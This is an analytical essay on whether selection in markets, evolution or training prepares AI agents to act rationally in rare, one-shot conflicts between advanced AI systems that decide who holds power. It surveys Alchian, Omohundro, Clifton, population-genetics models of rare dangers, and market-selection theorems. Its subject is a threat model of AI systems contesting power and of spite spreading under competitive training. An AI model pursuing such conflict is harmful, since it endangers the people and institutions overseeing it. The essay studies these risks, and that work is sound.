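# Why selection may fail to prepare agents for rare, one-shot, high-stakes conflicts

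## The claim that selection makes agents rational, and the objection from rare conflicts

Some economists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that competition makes agents rational. Agents who choose badly lose money, leave fewer offspring, or drop out of a training run, and agents who choose well replace them. After enough rounds, an observer can predict what the survivors will do by working out what a rational agent would do. People use this argument to predict the behavior of very advanced AI systems, since it seems to require no knowledge of how they will be built.

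One objection is that selection may not prepare agents for conflicts that happen rarely or only once. Suppose a clash between two advanced AI systems would largely settle who holds power afterwards. No earlier clash of that kind would have selected for agents that handle it well, and success at other tasks, such as trading, coding and winning small disputes, may not reliably predict how well an agent would handle it.

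### Selection, fitness and rationality

Selection is any process that keeps or copies agents, or the rules they follow, more often when they do better. The economist Alchian (1950) gives two examples in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. A plant grows toward the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more sun grow faster; the plant doesn't have to know that sun is good for it. For markets, he imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. Before long, every car still moving is on that road. Its drivers were merely lucky, though an onlooker might call them wise and foresighted.

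In AI training, engineers score a system's attempts at a task, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely. Developers also select among whole systems. The philosopher Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes how they keep, deploy and improve the most capable systems and abandon the rest. The parallel with nature has limits. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on what natural selection can and cannot teach about AI, stresses that AI systems are selected by people with foresight, who may choose for docility or any other trait they like. Developers can therefore try to test for good conduct in a war before there has been one, which natural selection cannot do.

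A selection process keeps or copies agents according to their fitness, which is measured by offspring in nature, wealth in markets, and reward in training. Small differences in fitness compound if they recur. Suppose one rule leaves 1.1 copies of itself per round and its rival leaves 1.0. If the better rule starts out in 1 percent of the population, it has a little over half after fifty rounds. Now suppose two rules lead to the same everyday behavior and differ only in what an agent would do in a war, and no war has happened yet. Both rules leave the same number of copies on average, so their shares of the population change only by chance, which biologists call drift. However many rounds pass without a war, the shares don't indicate which rule is better in one.

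Rationality, in what follows, means choosing what maximizes expected utility given one's beliefs. A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability the agent gives it, and add up:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(s, a)

Here each *s* is a way the world might be, Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in *s*, and U(s, a) is the utility of doing *a* if *s* is true. Bales starts with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected monetary value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3, so an agent who cares only about money, and values each pound equally, takes the bet.

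A choice that increases an agent's utility can reduce its fitness. A business owner who values short working days, for example, may choose rationally given his preferences and still lose the firm. So the argument that selection makes agents rational is strongest for mistakes that deprive an agent of something it needs to survive, such as money.

### From firms to AI systems

Alchian wanted economics to do without the assumption that firms maximize profits. Under uncertainty, he argued, that aim does not determine which action to take, because each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. He relied on market selection instead. Firms that make positive profits survive, whether through reasoning or luck, and firms that make losses disappear. Economists can still make predictions without the assumption. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he does not adjust his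 workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor per unit of capital now have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm still comes to use less labor.

Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read Alchian as permitting economists to model firms "as if" they were rational, although real firms are not and cannot be. Milton Friedman made that phrase famous in his 1953 essay on the method of economics. He wrote that an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the physics. Firms likewise behave as if they maximized expected returns, he argued, because those that stray far from maximizing returns soon go out of business.

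Alchian's claim is weaker than Friedman's. He argues that profit goes to whoever beats the actual competitors, just as someone wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Survival therefore shows only that a firm did better than its rivals in the situations they faced, not that it chose well by any absolute standard. Alchian adds that the more uncertain the world is, the more profits may go to the bold and lucky.

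The AI version of the argument includes a more precise account of how mistakes harm an agent. Omohundro (2008) predicted that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would try to approximate rational economic behavior. His reasoning is easiest to follow in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008. It starts from the expected utility theorem, according to which an agent that does not behave as if it maximized expected utility can be exploited, meaning that it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Competitors have a motive to find such weaknesses and profit from them, which pushes agents in an economy toward rationality. In nature, species exploit one another's errors, and natural selection tends to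 remove those errors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, generalized the point in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a 2015 entry in the online reference work Arbital. In his example, a traveler pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 for another to San Jose and $50 for a third back to Berkeley, ending up in the same place with $150 less. Optimization can remove this behavior without targeting irrationality, as long as the loss counts against the agent in a training reward, a fitness score or the agent's own review of its spending. With enough optimization of this sort, Yudkowsky argued, people will no longer be able to identify in advance any large incoherence in the agent's behavior that leads to such losses.

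*AI prediction case study 5* observes of Omohundro's argument that a proof that non-maximizers are exploitable does not directly imply that an AI will face any drive to become a maximizer. Bales goes further, holding that the exploitation argument fails as it stands. Some process has to turn the possible loss into pressure on the agent. The research group AI Impacts lists three possible sources of this pressure: the outside processes that produced the system, the system's own efforts, and the selection pressure on its existence. It also concedes that the situations in which an incoherent agent does worse "may not arise." This matters far more for a war between superintelligent systems, which would be rare, than for everyday choices such as taxi rides.

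### Why it matters whether the agents are rational

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton 2022, part of a series with Martin and DiGiovanni on conflict between AGIs) defines a costly conflict as an outcome that every party likes less than some other outcome they could have reached. AGIs, or artificial general intelligences, are systems at least as capable as people in all areas. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 20. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to B. Splitting the territory 60–40 gives them 60 and 40, so both gain 20 by not fighting. If the territory can't be divided, a lottery with the same odds gives the same expected payoffs. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) imagines the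 two sides drawing the result from a war simulator that both trust.

Clifton lists six reasons why "rational and intelligent" agents might fight, building on the political scientist James Fearon's work on rational explanations for war. Clifton takes "rational and intelligent" to mean maximizing expected utility. Three of the six reasons depend on equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy.

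- The agents have private information, about their strength or their willingness to fight, that they cannot or will not disclose. A state may gamble that its rival will give up quickly, and be wrong.
- They cannot credibly commit to a peaceful deal. A state that expects its rival to grow much stronger may attack now, because the rival has no way to bind its future self.
- They can neither divide the prize nor settle it by lottery.
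- They settle into an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one on offer. Clifton thinks this unlikely.
- They miscoordinate, as when each driver in a game of Chicken expects the other to swerve, or when both sides have made incompatible commitments.
- One side refuses to cooperate for fear that the other punishes cooperators, which Clifton calls implausible but cannot rule out.

Clifton believes the list is complete, apart from a few odd cases, and argues for this informally. But it is complete only for agents who maximize expected utility. Suppose state B in the example follows a fixed rule, "never take less than half." It rejects a final offer of 40 and fights for an expected 20, although by its own utilities it would rather have the 40. No hidden information, broken promise or clash of expectations explains this war. The usual remedies, such as better disclosure and firmer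 commitments, wouldn't prevent it either, because they help only if the agent responds to them.

Clifton acknowledges this gap in the 2020 agenda, warning that systems produced by evolutionary training methods may run on a tangle of heuristics that no utility function captures well. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that developers cannot safely leave the problem of catastrophic bargaining failure to the AI systems themselves, even if each system is faithful to its makers. If developers could be confident that selection makes agents rational, they could count on the systems to make no plain errors. That would remove one reason for worry, but Clifton's six causes would remain.

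### The objection

The argument below combines points from several writers, none of whom makes the whole argument. As above, a decisive conflict is one whose outcome largely settles who holds power afterwards, so the parties cannot repeat it.

- **P1.** Selection changes how agents behave in a kind of situation only through outcomes in that kind of situation, or through traits that also affect outcomes elsewhere.
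- **P2.** Decisive conflicts between advanced AI systems are too rare for their outcomes to sort agents beforehand.
- **P3.** Traits that selection favors elsewhere do not reliably yield rational behavior in such conflicts.
- **Conclusion.** That an agent has survived selection is weak evidence that it will act rationally in a decisive conflict.

Omohundro comes closest to P1, in the same talk where he argues for rational AI. He said that economics and evolution can put pressure only on behaviors that competitors are exploiting at the time. Alchian makes a similar point: "What really counts is the various actions actually tried," because the market picks its successes from those, not from a set of perfect actions. Neither dwells on P1's last clause, without which the premise would be false. For example, a heart that grew strong through generations of ordinary chases also pumps well in a flood,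 and a chess program plays sensibly in positions that never occurred in its training. With that clause, P1 is close to a truism, and the remaining dispute is about how much carries over from ordinary situations to rare ones.

None of these writers clearly asserts P2, but Alchian explains why frequency matters. He borrows a thought experiment from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, a game that takes no skill. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand if their heirs continued the game. Alchian concludes that a firm's survival for a hundred years proves nothing until one knows how many firms started out and the "size, risk, and frequency of each commitment." An AI system that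 has completed a million tasks has a long record of small commitments but no record in decisive conflicts, and it may well not survive its first one. The outcome of such a conflict will select among agents, since it may eliminate the loser, but too late to have shaped the agents who fought.

P2 is still an empirical claim. It would be false if smaller conflicts resembled the decisive one closely enough to serve as practice, or if developers could stage convincing versions of it.

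The argument therefore depends mostly on P3. Bales most directly raises the possibility that AGIs might behave as if they maximized expected utility only in the situations they are most likely to meet, because doing so everywhere takes a great deal of computation and brings little benefit. In his Arbital entry, Yudkowsky similarly allows that an advanced agent might keep a particular incoherence if some optimization pressure is strong enough to produce such an agent but sure to overlook that incoherence. The rule "never take less than half" shows how this could happen. It may help an agent over a long run of small bargains, because a reputation for toughness brings better offers later, but after a decisive conflict there are no later bargains in which the agent could benefit from that reputation.

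Two other sources partly support P3. Clifton notes that if training keeps the agents with the best scores relative to others, agents have reason to sacrifice some of their own performance to hurt a rival's, and spite can spread. A spiteful agent may still be perfectly rational in the sense used here, if harm to others is one of the things it wants. So the example shows that selection in ordinary situations can produce an unwelcome trait that persists in a war, but P3 requires more than that. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that deploying AI systems changes the environment they act in, so that conditions drift away from those of training. They discuss cooperation rather than rationality, but if they are right about the drift, good conduct in training is a less reliable guide to good conduct afterwards.

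Invented figures can illustrate how weak the evidence from survival might be. Suppose an observer gives even odds that a certain agent would act rationally in a decisive conflict. Suppose also that selection in frequent situations (those met often enough for their outcomes to affect which agents stay) lets through 90 percent of the agents who would act rationally in such a conflict and 85 percent of those who would not. Learning that this agent survived should then raise the observer's estimate from 50 percent to about 51. If only 10 percent of the second group survived, the estimate should rise to 90 percent. Nobody has measured the second group's actual survival rate, but anyone who accepts P3 thinks it is nearer to 85 percent, while anyone who expects rationality to carry over from frequent situations thinks it is far lower.

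The stronger claim that agents *will* be irrational in decisive conflicts does not follow from these figures, because the observer's confidence never fell below where it started in either case. Survival was a poor reason to raise that confidence, but there may be better reasons. Omohundro himself gave one, arguing that a system that examines and rewrites its own design will consider every possible vulnerability, including those that rivals do not yet exploit, and will remove them all if doing so takes few enough resources. Such a system could become rational without waiting for outcomes to expose its flaws, but it would have to do so before a decisive conflict. Clifton points out that early systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can redesign themselves, or before they can reflect on their own thinking well enough to anticipate such conflicts.

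Irrational agents also would not always fight more than rational ones. In Clifton's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get −1 each and two who defect get −2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Two rational agents who meet once and cannot bind themselves to cooperate will both defect. Two agents who cooperate out of unreasoned habit would each get one point more than those rational agents.

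## How often a danger must recur for natural selection to prepare a population

P2 is the premise that decisive conflicts between advanced AI systems are too rare for selection to sort agents beforehand. Evaluating it requires knowing how rare is too rare. Population genetics, the mathematics of how the mix of types in a population changes, offers an answer. Biologists worked out this answer while studying other questions, such as how plants evolved to resprout after wildfires that may strike only once in a thousand years.

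In *Risk management in biological evolution*, Wagner (2003) asks how frequent and how severe a life-threatening danger must be before selection can produce and keep a defense against it. He studies dangers so rare that an individual may never meet one, but leaves aside meteor strikes, against which he thinks no defense could evolve.

### Dangers that strike one individual at a time

Take two types of organism that reproduce by copying themselves. One type has a trait that protects it against a rare danger, and the other lacks it. The danger kills unprotected organisms at a rate d0 per year and protected ones at a lower rate dr. Protection usually costs something, such as energy, so the protected type has a birth rate br that may be lower than the unprotected type's b0. The net benefit of protection is the deaths it averts minus the births it costs:

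Δr = (d0 − dr) − (b0 − br)

In a large population, the protected type's share *p* grows at the rate Δr · p(1 − p), so the type spreads whenever Δr is positive.

Wagner's example has 100,000 unprotected organisms with a yearly death risk of 0.001 and 100,000 protected ones with a risk of 0.0001. Protection does not otherwise reduce survival or reproduction. On average, the danger kills 100 unprotected organisms and 10 protected ones a year, yet Wagner estimates that a single family line would go more than 1,000 years before losing a member to it. With Δr = 0.0009, the protected type takes about 5,100 years to grow from half the population to 99 percent. If protection lowered the yearly birth rate by more than 0.0009, the protected type would die out, even though the trait prevents nine in ten of these deaths.

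Mutation works against the trait. Suppose copying errors destroy it at a rate ν and nothing ever restores it. The protected type's share stops changing when the gain from selection, Δr · p(1 − p), equals the loss, ν · p. Solving for *p* gives

p = 1 − ν/Δr

With Δr = 0.0009 and ν = 0.00009, the formula 1 − ν/Δr gives 0.9, so 90 percent of the population keeps the trait. If ν is larger than Δr, the result is negative, which means that the trait disappears. Wagner treats the formula's result as a minimum because mutation or an exchange of genes may also bring the trait back.

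This calculation ignores drift, the part of the change that is due to chance, because luck affects which organisms become parents. Suppose the 200,000 organisms start out half protected and half unprotected, and a generation takes a year. In one year selection raises the protected share by about 0.02 percentage points, while chance moves it by about 0.1 points up or down. The chance movements partly cancel over time, but the effects of selection add up, so after 1,000 years selection has raised the share to about 71 percent, give or take three or four points because of chance. In a population of 100, chance moves the share by about five points in a year, and one type usually takes over within a few hundred years by chance alone.

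Wagner's condition for ignoring drift is that N · Δr is well above 1, where N is the number of organisms. This product is 180 in the population of 200,000 and 0.09 in the population of 100. When N · Δr is far below 1, selection cannot keep the trait in the population, whatever the mutation rate.

Selection can prepare a population for a danger that very few of its members ever face, as long as some members face it in every generation.

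### Dangers that strike everyone at once

Suppose each of the 500,000 houses in a city has one chance in 1,000 of burning down in a given year. Most families never have a fire, but the city has about 500 a year, and brick houses outlast wooden ones. Now suppose that instead of fires, the city faces one chance in 1,000 each year that a dam above it will burst and sweep away every house not built on stilts. Each house without stilts has the same yearly risk of being destroyed as before, but until the dam bursts, stilts add to the cost of a house without making it last any longer.

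A decisive conflict would settle who holds power for all the contenders at once, so having many contenders does not supply many examples of such a conflict. It is like a burst dam, which is rare for a whole city, rather than a house fire, which is rare for each house but common across the city.

To model population-wide dangers, Wagner imagines a large number of separate populations, each of which starts with both types. Disasters wipe out all the unprotected members of a population at a rate d0 and all the protected members at a lower rate dr, independently of each other. If a disaster has a constant rate *d*, the probability that it has not yet happened by time *t* is e^(−d·t). At time *t*, then, a population is in one of four states:

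- It still has both types, with probability e^(−d0·t) · e^(−dr·t).
- It has only the protected type, with probability (1 − e^(−d0·t)) · e^(−dr·t).
- It has only the unprotected type, with probability e^(−d0·t) · (1 − e^(−dr·t)).
- It has died out, with probability (1 − e^(−d0·t)) · (1 − e^(−dr·t)).

To find the share of surviving populations that hold only the protected type, divide the probability of that state by the probability that the population has not died out:

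share = (1 − e^(−d0·t)) · e^(−dr·t) / [1 − (1 − e^(−d0·t)) · (1 − e^(−dr·t))]

(The shorter formula Wagner prints for this share does not follow from his four probabilities.) The table gives the results when the protected type faces a tenth of the unprotected type's risk. d0·t is the unprotected type's accumulated risk by time *t*, so a value of 1 means enough time has passed for one disaster on average.

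| d0·t | dr·t | Populations that have died out | Survivors with only the protected type | Survivors with both types | Survivors with only the unprotected type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 6% | 61% | 35% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 39% | 99% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

In the top row, nine in ten surviving populations still have their original mixture. When d0·t is small, the share with only the protected type is close to d0·t, which is roughly the probability that the disaster has already happened. Selection therefore can't prepare a population before its first disaster. It sorts populations thoroughly only after enough time for several disasters, and by then 39 percent of the populations in this example no longer exist.

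Wagner concludes, more hopefully, that in the long run almost all surviving populations contain the protected type, however much protection otherwise reduces fitness and however often mutation destroys it. This follows from his model, but only with many populations and a great deal of time. He also points out that every population in the model eventually dies out.

### How frequency and population size trade off

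Some organisms deal with rare dangers by bet-hedging, which means giving up some success in ordinary conditions to avoid ruin in bad ones. In *Q&A: Evolutionary capacitance*, the biologist Joanna Masel gives the example of an annual plant. If all its seeds sprouted in the same bad year, the whole line would die, so it is better for some seeds to stay dormant.

The standard theory of bet-hedging uses geometric mean fitness, which over ten generations is the tenth root of the product of the ten fitness values. The values are multiplied because each generation's offspring are the next generation's parents. One generation without surviving offspring makes the whole product zero, so a plant that can't survive drought has a geometric mean fitness of zero in a period that includes a drought, no matter how well it grows in wet years. The theory therefore seems to imply that selection will prepare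 populations for even very rare disasters.

That promise holds for infinite populations. King and Masel (2007), in *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios*, worked out what happens in finite ones, where selection may be too weak if the bad environment seldom comes. In their model, organisms may follow a rule that makes them switch at random to another form, which has an advantage *s* in a rare environment. The population has N members and meets the rare environment at a rate θ. King and Masel found that selection favors switching by a ratio of at least R roughly when both of these conditions hold:

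sN > log R and θN > √R

Because mutation in the model is rare and equally likely in both directions, one can read R as how many times more often a population would have the switching rule than lack it. If R = 100, the conditions become sN > 4.6 (using the natural logarithm) and θN > 10. With θ measured per generation, a population of 1,000 then has to meet the rare environment more than once every 100 generations, and switching has to bring an advantage of more than 0.0046 there. A population of a million has to meet it more than once every 100,000 generations.

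The frequency condition doesn't contain *s*, so according to these approximations even an enormous advantage in the rare environment can't make up for a θ that is too low. *Mean Evolutionary Dynamics for Stochastically Switching Environments* (2013) finds that a type with a very large advantage in a very rare event may be very likely to take over. This seems to contradict the frequency condition, but the paper's model redraws the environment each time one individual reproduces and another dies. In a population of 1,000, an event with a probability of 0.001 per birth would come up about once a generation, which would be frequent in King and Masel's model.

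### Simulated birds and rare floods

Haaland and Botero (2019), in *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes*, simulated birds that nest in reeds beside a river. Predators take more chicks from high nests, but floods destroy low ones. Without a flood, a nest at height *z*, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a success of 1 − *z*. A flood reaches 0.4 and destroys any affected nest below that height. A nest on the ground therefore has a success of 1 without a flood and 0 if a flood affects it, while a nest at 0.4 always has a success of 0.6.

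Each simulation began with 5,000 birds nesting at random heights. Chicks inherited their parent's nest height, with a small mutation one time in a thousand. Haaland and Botero varied the yearly probability of a flood, the share of nests it affected and the number of times each bird nested during its one-year life. They ran each combination 100 times, letting the population evolve for 2,000 generations in each run.

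Nearly all surviving populations ended up nesting on the ground or just above flood level. They moved up when floods were frequent and affected most nests, and when birds nested only a few times. They moved down when floods spared part of the population or birds had several attempts, because successful nests then made up for the drowned ones.

A formula in the paper shows how much depends on whether a flood spares anyone. For birds that nest once, it gives the long-run fitness of a nest height as

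W = M^(1−p) · [(1 − s) · M + s · E]^p

Here M is success in dry years, E is success in a flooded nest, *p* is the yearly probability of a flood, and *s* is now the share of nests affected. Suppose *p* is 0.05, which means one flood every 20 years on average. If a flood hits 99 percent of nests, ground nesting scores 0.01^0.05, or about 0.79, which beats the 0.6 for nesting at flood level. If it hits every nest, ground nesting scores zero. In theory, selection should therefore strongly favor high nests when floods hit every nest.

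In the simulations, many of those populations died out instead. When floods affected every nest but came only once in 20 years on average, and birds nested only once or twice, ground nesters typically outcompeted high nesters during the long dry intervals, even though nesting high was the better rule over the long run. The next floods then left too few birds to keep the population going. In dry years, ground nesters have a success of 1 against 0.6 for high nesters, so they can grow from 1 percent of the population to half of it in about nine years. A given stretch of nine years has a 63 percent chance of passing without a flood.

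After the 2,000 generations, Haaland and Botero suddenly made the floods higher, wider or more frequent. The high-nesting populations coped well with floods of the old kind but were vulnerable to higher ones. Selection had favored nests just above the level of past floods, because any extra height would have meant fewer chicks.

### How long an unused defense lasts

A population may also have acquired a defense long ago, when the danger was more common. It is then prepared only if the danger recurs before the defense has decayed.

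Masel, King and Maughan (2007), in *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis*, modeled how long plasticity, an organism's ability to change its form or behavior when its environment changes, lasts when it is rarely needed. In their model, mutation destroys plasticity, and organisms without it have an advantage in ordinary times, but an event that kills all organisms lacking it strikes at a rate θ per generation. The average time until plasticity would disappear without such events is τ. In a single large population, plasticity lasts for an average of at least 10^8 generations if τ > 18/θ, meaning that it would take more than 18 times as long to disappear as the average wait between events. The online abstract prints 10^8 as "108," almost certainly because the superscript was lost. If an event came every 100 generations, τ would have to exceed 1,800 generations,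 so a guarantee of only 108 generations would be useless.

The factor of 18 looks large because events in the model come at random. One exceptionally long gap, in which the ability disappears, is more dangerous than a long average wait. The chance that a given gap lasts at least 18 times the average is e^(−18), about 1 in 66 million.

A population is more likely to lose a rarely needed ability if the need arises at random rather than at regular intervals. The bacterium *E. coli* can live on a sugar called ribose, but in the laboratory this ability slows its growth by 1 to 2 percent. Wagner calculates that a population of 30 million would take 2,792 generations to lose the ability entirely in an environment where it was no use. He concludes that the ability could last indefinitely if ribose became essential every 2,500 generations, which holds if the intervals are regular. If they are random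 with the same average, about one in three is longer than 2,792 generations. By the condition of Masel and colleagues, a single population would need ribose to become essential about every 155 generations to keep the ability safely.

They also found that τ depends mainly on 1/(m + s/2), and only logarithmically on population size. A thousandfold larger population therefore delays the loss by far less than a thousandfold, while a defense that lowers fitness even slightly is lost much sooner. With a mutation rate of one in a million, a defense that lowers fitness by a tenth of a percent decays several hundred times faster than one that doesn't lower it at all.

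### Evidence that rare defenses can persist

By the same arithmetic, a population can keep an unused defense for a long time if the defense barely reduces fitness. Wagner cites an experiment in which researchers grew 100 populations of *E. coli* on rich food, where many of the bacteria's abilities were useless. After 1,000 generations, only about 3 percent of cell lines had detectable mutations that impaired their metabolism, although the tests covered some 700 genes. The researchers had also repeatedly cut the populations down to very small numbers, which helps harmful mutations accumulate.

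Even burdensome defenses sometimes persist. In some laboratory cultures, a gene that protects *E. coli* against the antibiotic streptomycin remained after more than 10,000 generations without the drug, although it had originally slowed growth severely. The bacteria had acquired another mutation that partly offset this slowdown, and losing the resistance gene then harmed them. A defense may survive because it comes to serve some other purpose. This possibility matters for whether rationality carries over from ordinary situations. But Wagner doesn't think all genes have everyday uses. Parasites and other organisms that live in very stable conditions inside a host eventually lose most of their genes.

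Wagner gives the example of viruses that insert their DNA into a bacterium and lie dormant there, copying themselves whenever the host divides. When something threatens the host's life, such a virus can produce many new particles and escape. Wagner supposes that mutation disables this escape mechanism at a rate ν of 10^(−6) per generation and that the mechanism's net benefit Δr is 10^(−5). By the formula 1 − ν/Δr, 90 percent of the viruses would then have a working mechanism. At 100 to 300 bacterial generations a year, that benefit corresponds to one life-threatening event every 300 to 1,000 years.

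Having many separate populations also helps. In the model of Masel and colleagues, a modest number of them relaxes the condition from τ > 18/θ to τ > 1.3/θ. Ribose shortages could then be about 2,100 generations apart instead of 155. If one population loses the ability and dies in the next shortage, others still have it.

A small population can be better prepared for harsh periods than a large one. Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026), in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, simulated organisms that can have two kinds of offspring, a fast-growing kind that dies quickly in harsh periods and a slow-growing kind that mostly survives them. Average growth was highest when about 80 percent of offspring were fast-growing, and the risk of extinction was lowest when almost none were. Large populations evolved toward the mix with the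 highest growth, while populations limited to 100 members evolved toward a safer mix.

This result counts against a simple rule that selection needs large populations to produce caution. However, it probably has little bearing on one-shot dangers, because harsh periods in the simulation were about as frequent as births. The researchers also started a new population after every extinction and averaged over the whole series, in which safer strategies take up more time because they last longer. The small populations therefore became safer on average over a history that included many extinctions.

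Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) describe a different mechanism in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*. They simulated 1,000 organisms in a world with ten possible environments and penalized plasticity, so that in any single environment an organism would do better without it. Plasticity still evolved when the environment changed every generation. Each organism lived in only one environment, but the population never had time to adapt fully to any of them, and it carried some of its earlier adjustments into the next one. When each environment lasted about 4,000 generations, the population first adapted to the current environment and then lost its plasticity.

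Weak or hurried selection can thus build a general ability that thorough selection would remove. But Rago and colleagues made this easier by designing the ten environments so that one simple response suited them all. A decisive conflict may not resemble ordinary competition as closely as those environments resembled one another.

### Applying the models to a few AI systems

These models assume simple inheritance, steady rates and recurring dangers. Several of their other assumptions do not hold for a handful of leading AI systems.

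The most obvious obstacle is the small size of the population. Suppose ten systems compete and developers replace them with a new generation every year. With R = 100, King and Masel's condition θN > 10 would require more than one decisive conflict per generation. Even with R = 2, it would require one about every seven generations. Their approximations may not be accurate for a population of ten, so these numbers are only a rough sign that the requirement is severe. A developer may run a million copies of one system, which would provide plenty of evidence about mishaps that strike copies one at a time. But if developers keep or abandon the model as a whole, all the copies count as one candidate for selection, and every copy would share any flaw in how the model handles war.

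The more hopeful results, Wagner's long-run argument and the lenient condition of Masel and colleagues, also depend on many populations meeting their disasters separately, so that some survive when others die out. Rival AI systems would probably share one economy and one set of governments. If a conflict settled who held power everywhere, no separate population of AI systems would remain to replace the losers and show that a different rule would have worked better. Market competition also differs from natural selection because it sorts agents by wealth, not by number of offspring.

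The evidence on slow decay also applies only to defenses that already exist. Bacteria that can live on ribose had ancestors for which the ability was useful. AI systems have not been through decisive conflicts in which selection could have built a defense, so slow decay helps only if the defense came from somewhere else. A system might get a sound rule for war from abilities that are useful every day, or by luck.

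AI systems have an advantage because their developers can foresee a danger and select for a defense before it strikes. In all these models, variation is blind, and selection makes a defense common only after the danger, or something like it, has struck. How well developers would choose depends on their tests and predictions, which the formulas for ν, N and θ do not cover.

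## Market selection and losses that seldom occur

In a market, traders whose bets pay off have more to bet with the next year, and traders whose bets fail have less. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) cautions against taking the likeness to natural selection too far, since it is hard to find anything in a market that works like a gene. Market selection also needs only two traders, while the need for a large population was the most obvious obstacle to applying the biological models to a handful of AI systems. But wealth moves according to how bets turn out, and bets on a rare event turn out the same way nearly every year.

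### Two traders and a crash

Suppose a market crash has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, whatever happened in earlier years. Trader A believes this, but Trader B believes the chance is 0.01 percent. Each year they can buy two kinds of claim, one that pays if there is a crash and one that pays if there isn't. Economists call a market complete when people can trade claims on every possible outcome, as A and B can here.

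Both traders divide their money between the two claims in proportion to their beliefs. This is the best policy for someone with logarithmic utility, who values every doubling of wealth equally. If they start with $100 each, A puts $1 on a crash and $99 on calm, while B puts one cent on a crash and $99.99 on calm. The holders of the winning claims then divide the $200 in proportion to their stakes. After a calm year, A has $99.50 and B has $100.50. After a crash, A has $198 and B has $2.

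Blume and Easley's survey gives the general rule for such a market. Each year, B's wealth relative to A's changes by the factor

(B's probability for what happened) / (A's probability for what happened)

This factor is about 1.01 (0.9999/0.99) in a calm year and 0.01 (0.0001/0.01) in a crash, so B needs about 463 calm years to make up for one crash.

To find out who wins in the long run, take logarithms, so that the yearly changes add up instead of multiplying. On average, the logarithm of A's wealth relative to B's grows each year by

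0.01 · ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.046 − 0.010 = 0.036

This number is a relative entropy, a measure of how far a trader's beliefs are from the truth. If p(s) is the true probability of outcome *s* and q(s) is the probability the trader gives it, then

I(q) = Σ p(s) · ln[p(s)/q(s)]

The result is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct, and positive otherwise. Over a long enough period, the actual average settles near 0.036, so A ends up with nearly all the wealth. At that rate, B's relative wealth halves about every 19 years.

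B gains a little in almost every year and then loses nearly everything at once, a pattern the average does not show. The table shows how the two traders do for as long as no crash comes.

| Years | Chance of no crash so far | B's wealth as a multiple of A's, if none | Price of a $1 crash claim, if none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.10 | 0.48 cents |
| 50 | 60% | 1.64 | 0.38 cents |
| 100 | 37% | 2.70 | 0.28 cents |
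| 200 | 13% | 7.32 | 0.13 cents |

There is therefore about a 60 percent chance that 50 years pass without a crash, which leaves B 64 percent ahead. A becomes more likely than B to be the richer only after 69 years.

The last column follows from another result in the survey, that the price of a claim is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. A claim that pays $1 in a crash is really worth 1 cent. Its price starts at about half a cent and falls every calm year, because B holds a growing share of the wealth. Blume and Easley show that the weights change exactly as a Bayesian's confidence in two rival theories would. Fifty calm years are mild evidence for B's theory, even though it is false.

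Mistakes about frequent events reduce wealth much faster. If someone thinks a fair coin lands heads 40 percent of the time, the relative entropy of his error is 0.020 per toss, so one bet on the coin does less damage on average than one year of B's error. But if he bets every trading day, his wealth relative to an accurate rival's halves about every 34 trading days. If crashes came once in 1,000 years and B still underestimated their frequency a hundredfold, B's relative wealth would take about 190 years to halve.

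### The general results and their conditions

A's victory is a simple case of several theorems. In 1992 Blume and Easley showed that among traders who save the same share of their wealth, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth next period eventually hold all the wealth. Sandroni (2000) observes in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that if nobody follows that rule, the richest traders need not be the most accurate. Sandroni also showed that when traders choose how much to save, care equally about the future, and include some with correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended this result to complete markets in general, as long as the total supply of goods stays within fixed bounds.

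When the odds are the same every year, a trader's survival depends on an index:

ln β − I(q)

Here β is the trader's discount factor, the weight he gives to next year's utility relative to this year's. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing. Patience can therefore make up for bad beliefs. With logarithmic utility, traders reinvest the fraction β of their wealth each year. If A reinvests 95 percent and B reinvests 99 percent, B has the higher index, and A's consumption eventually falls to almost nothing.

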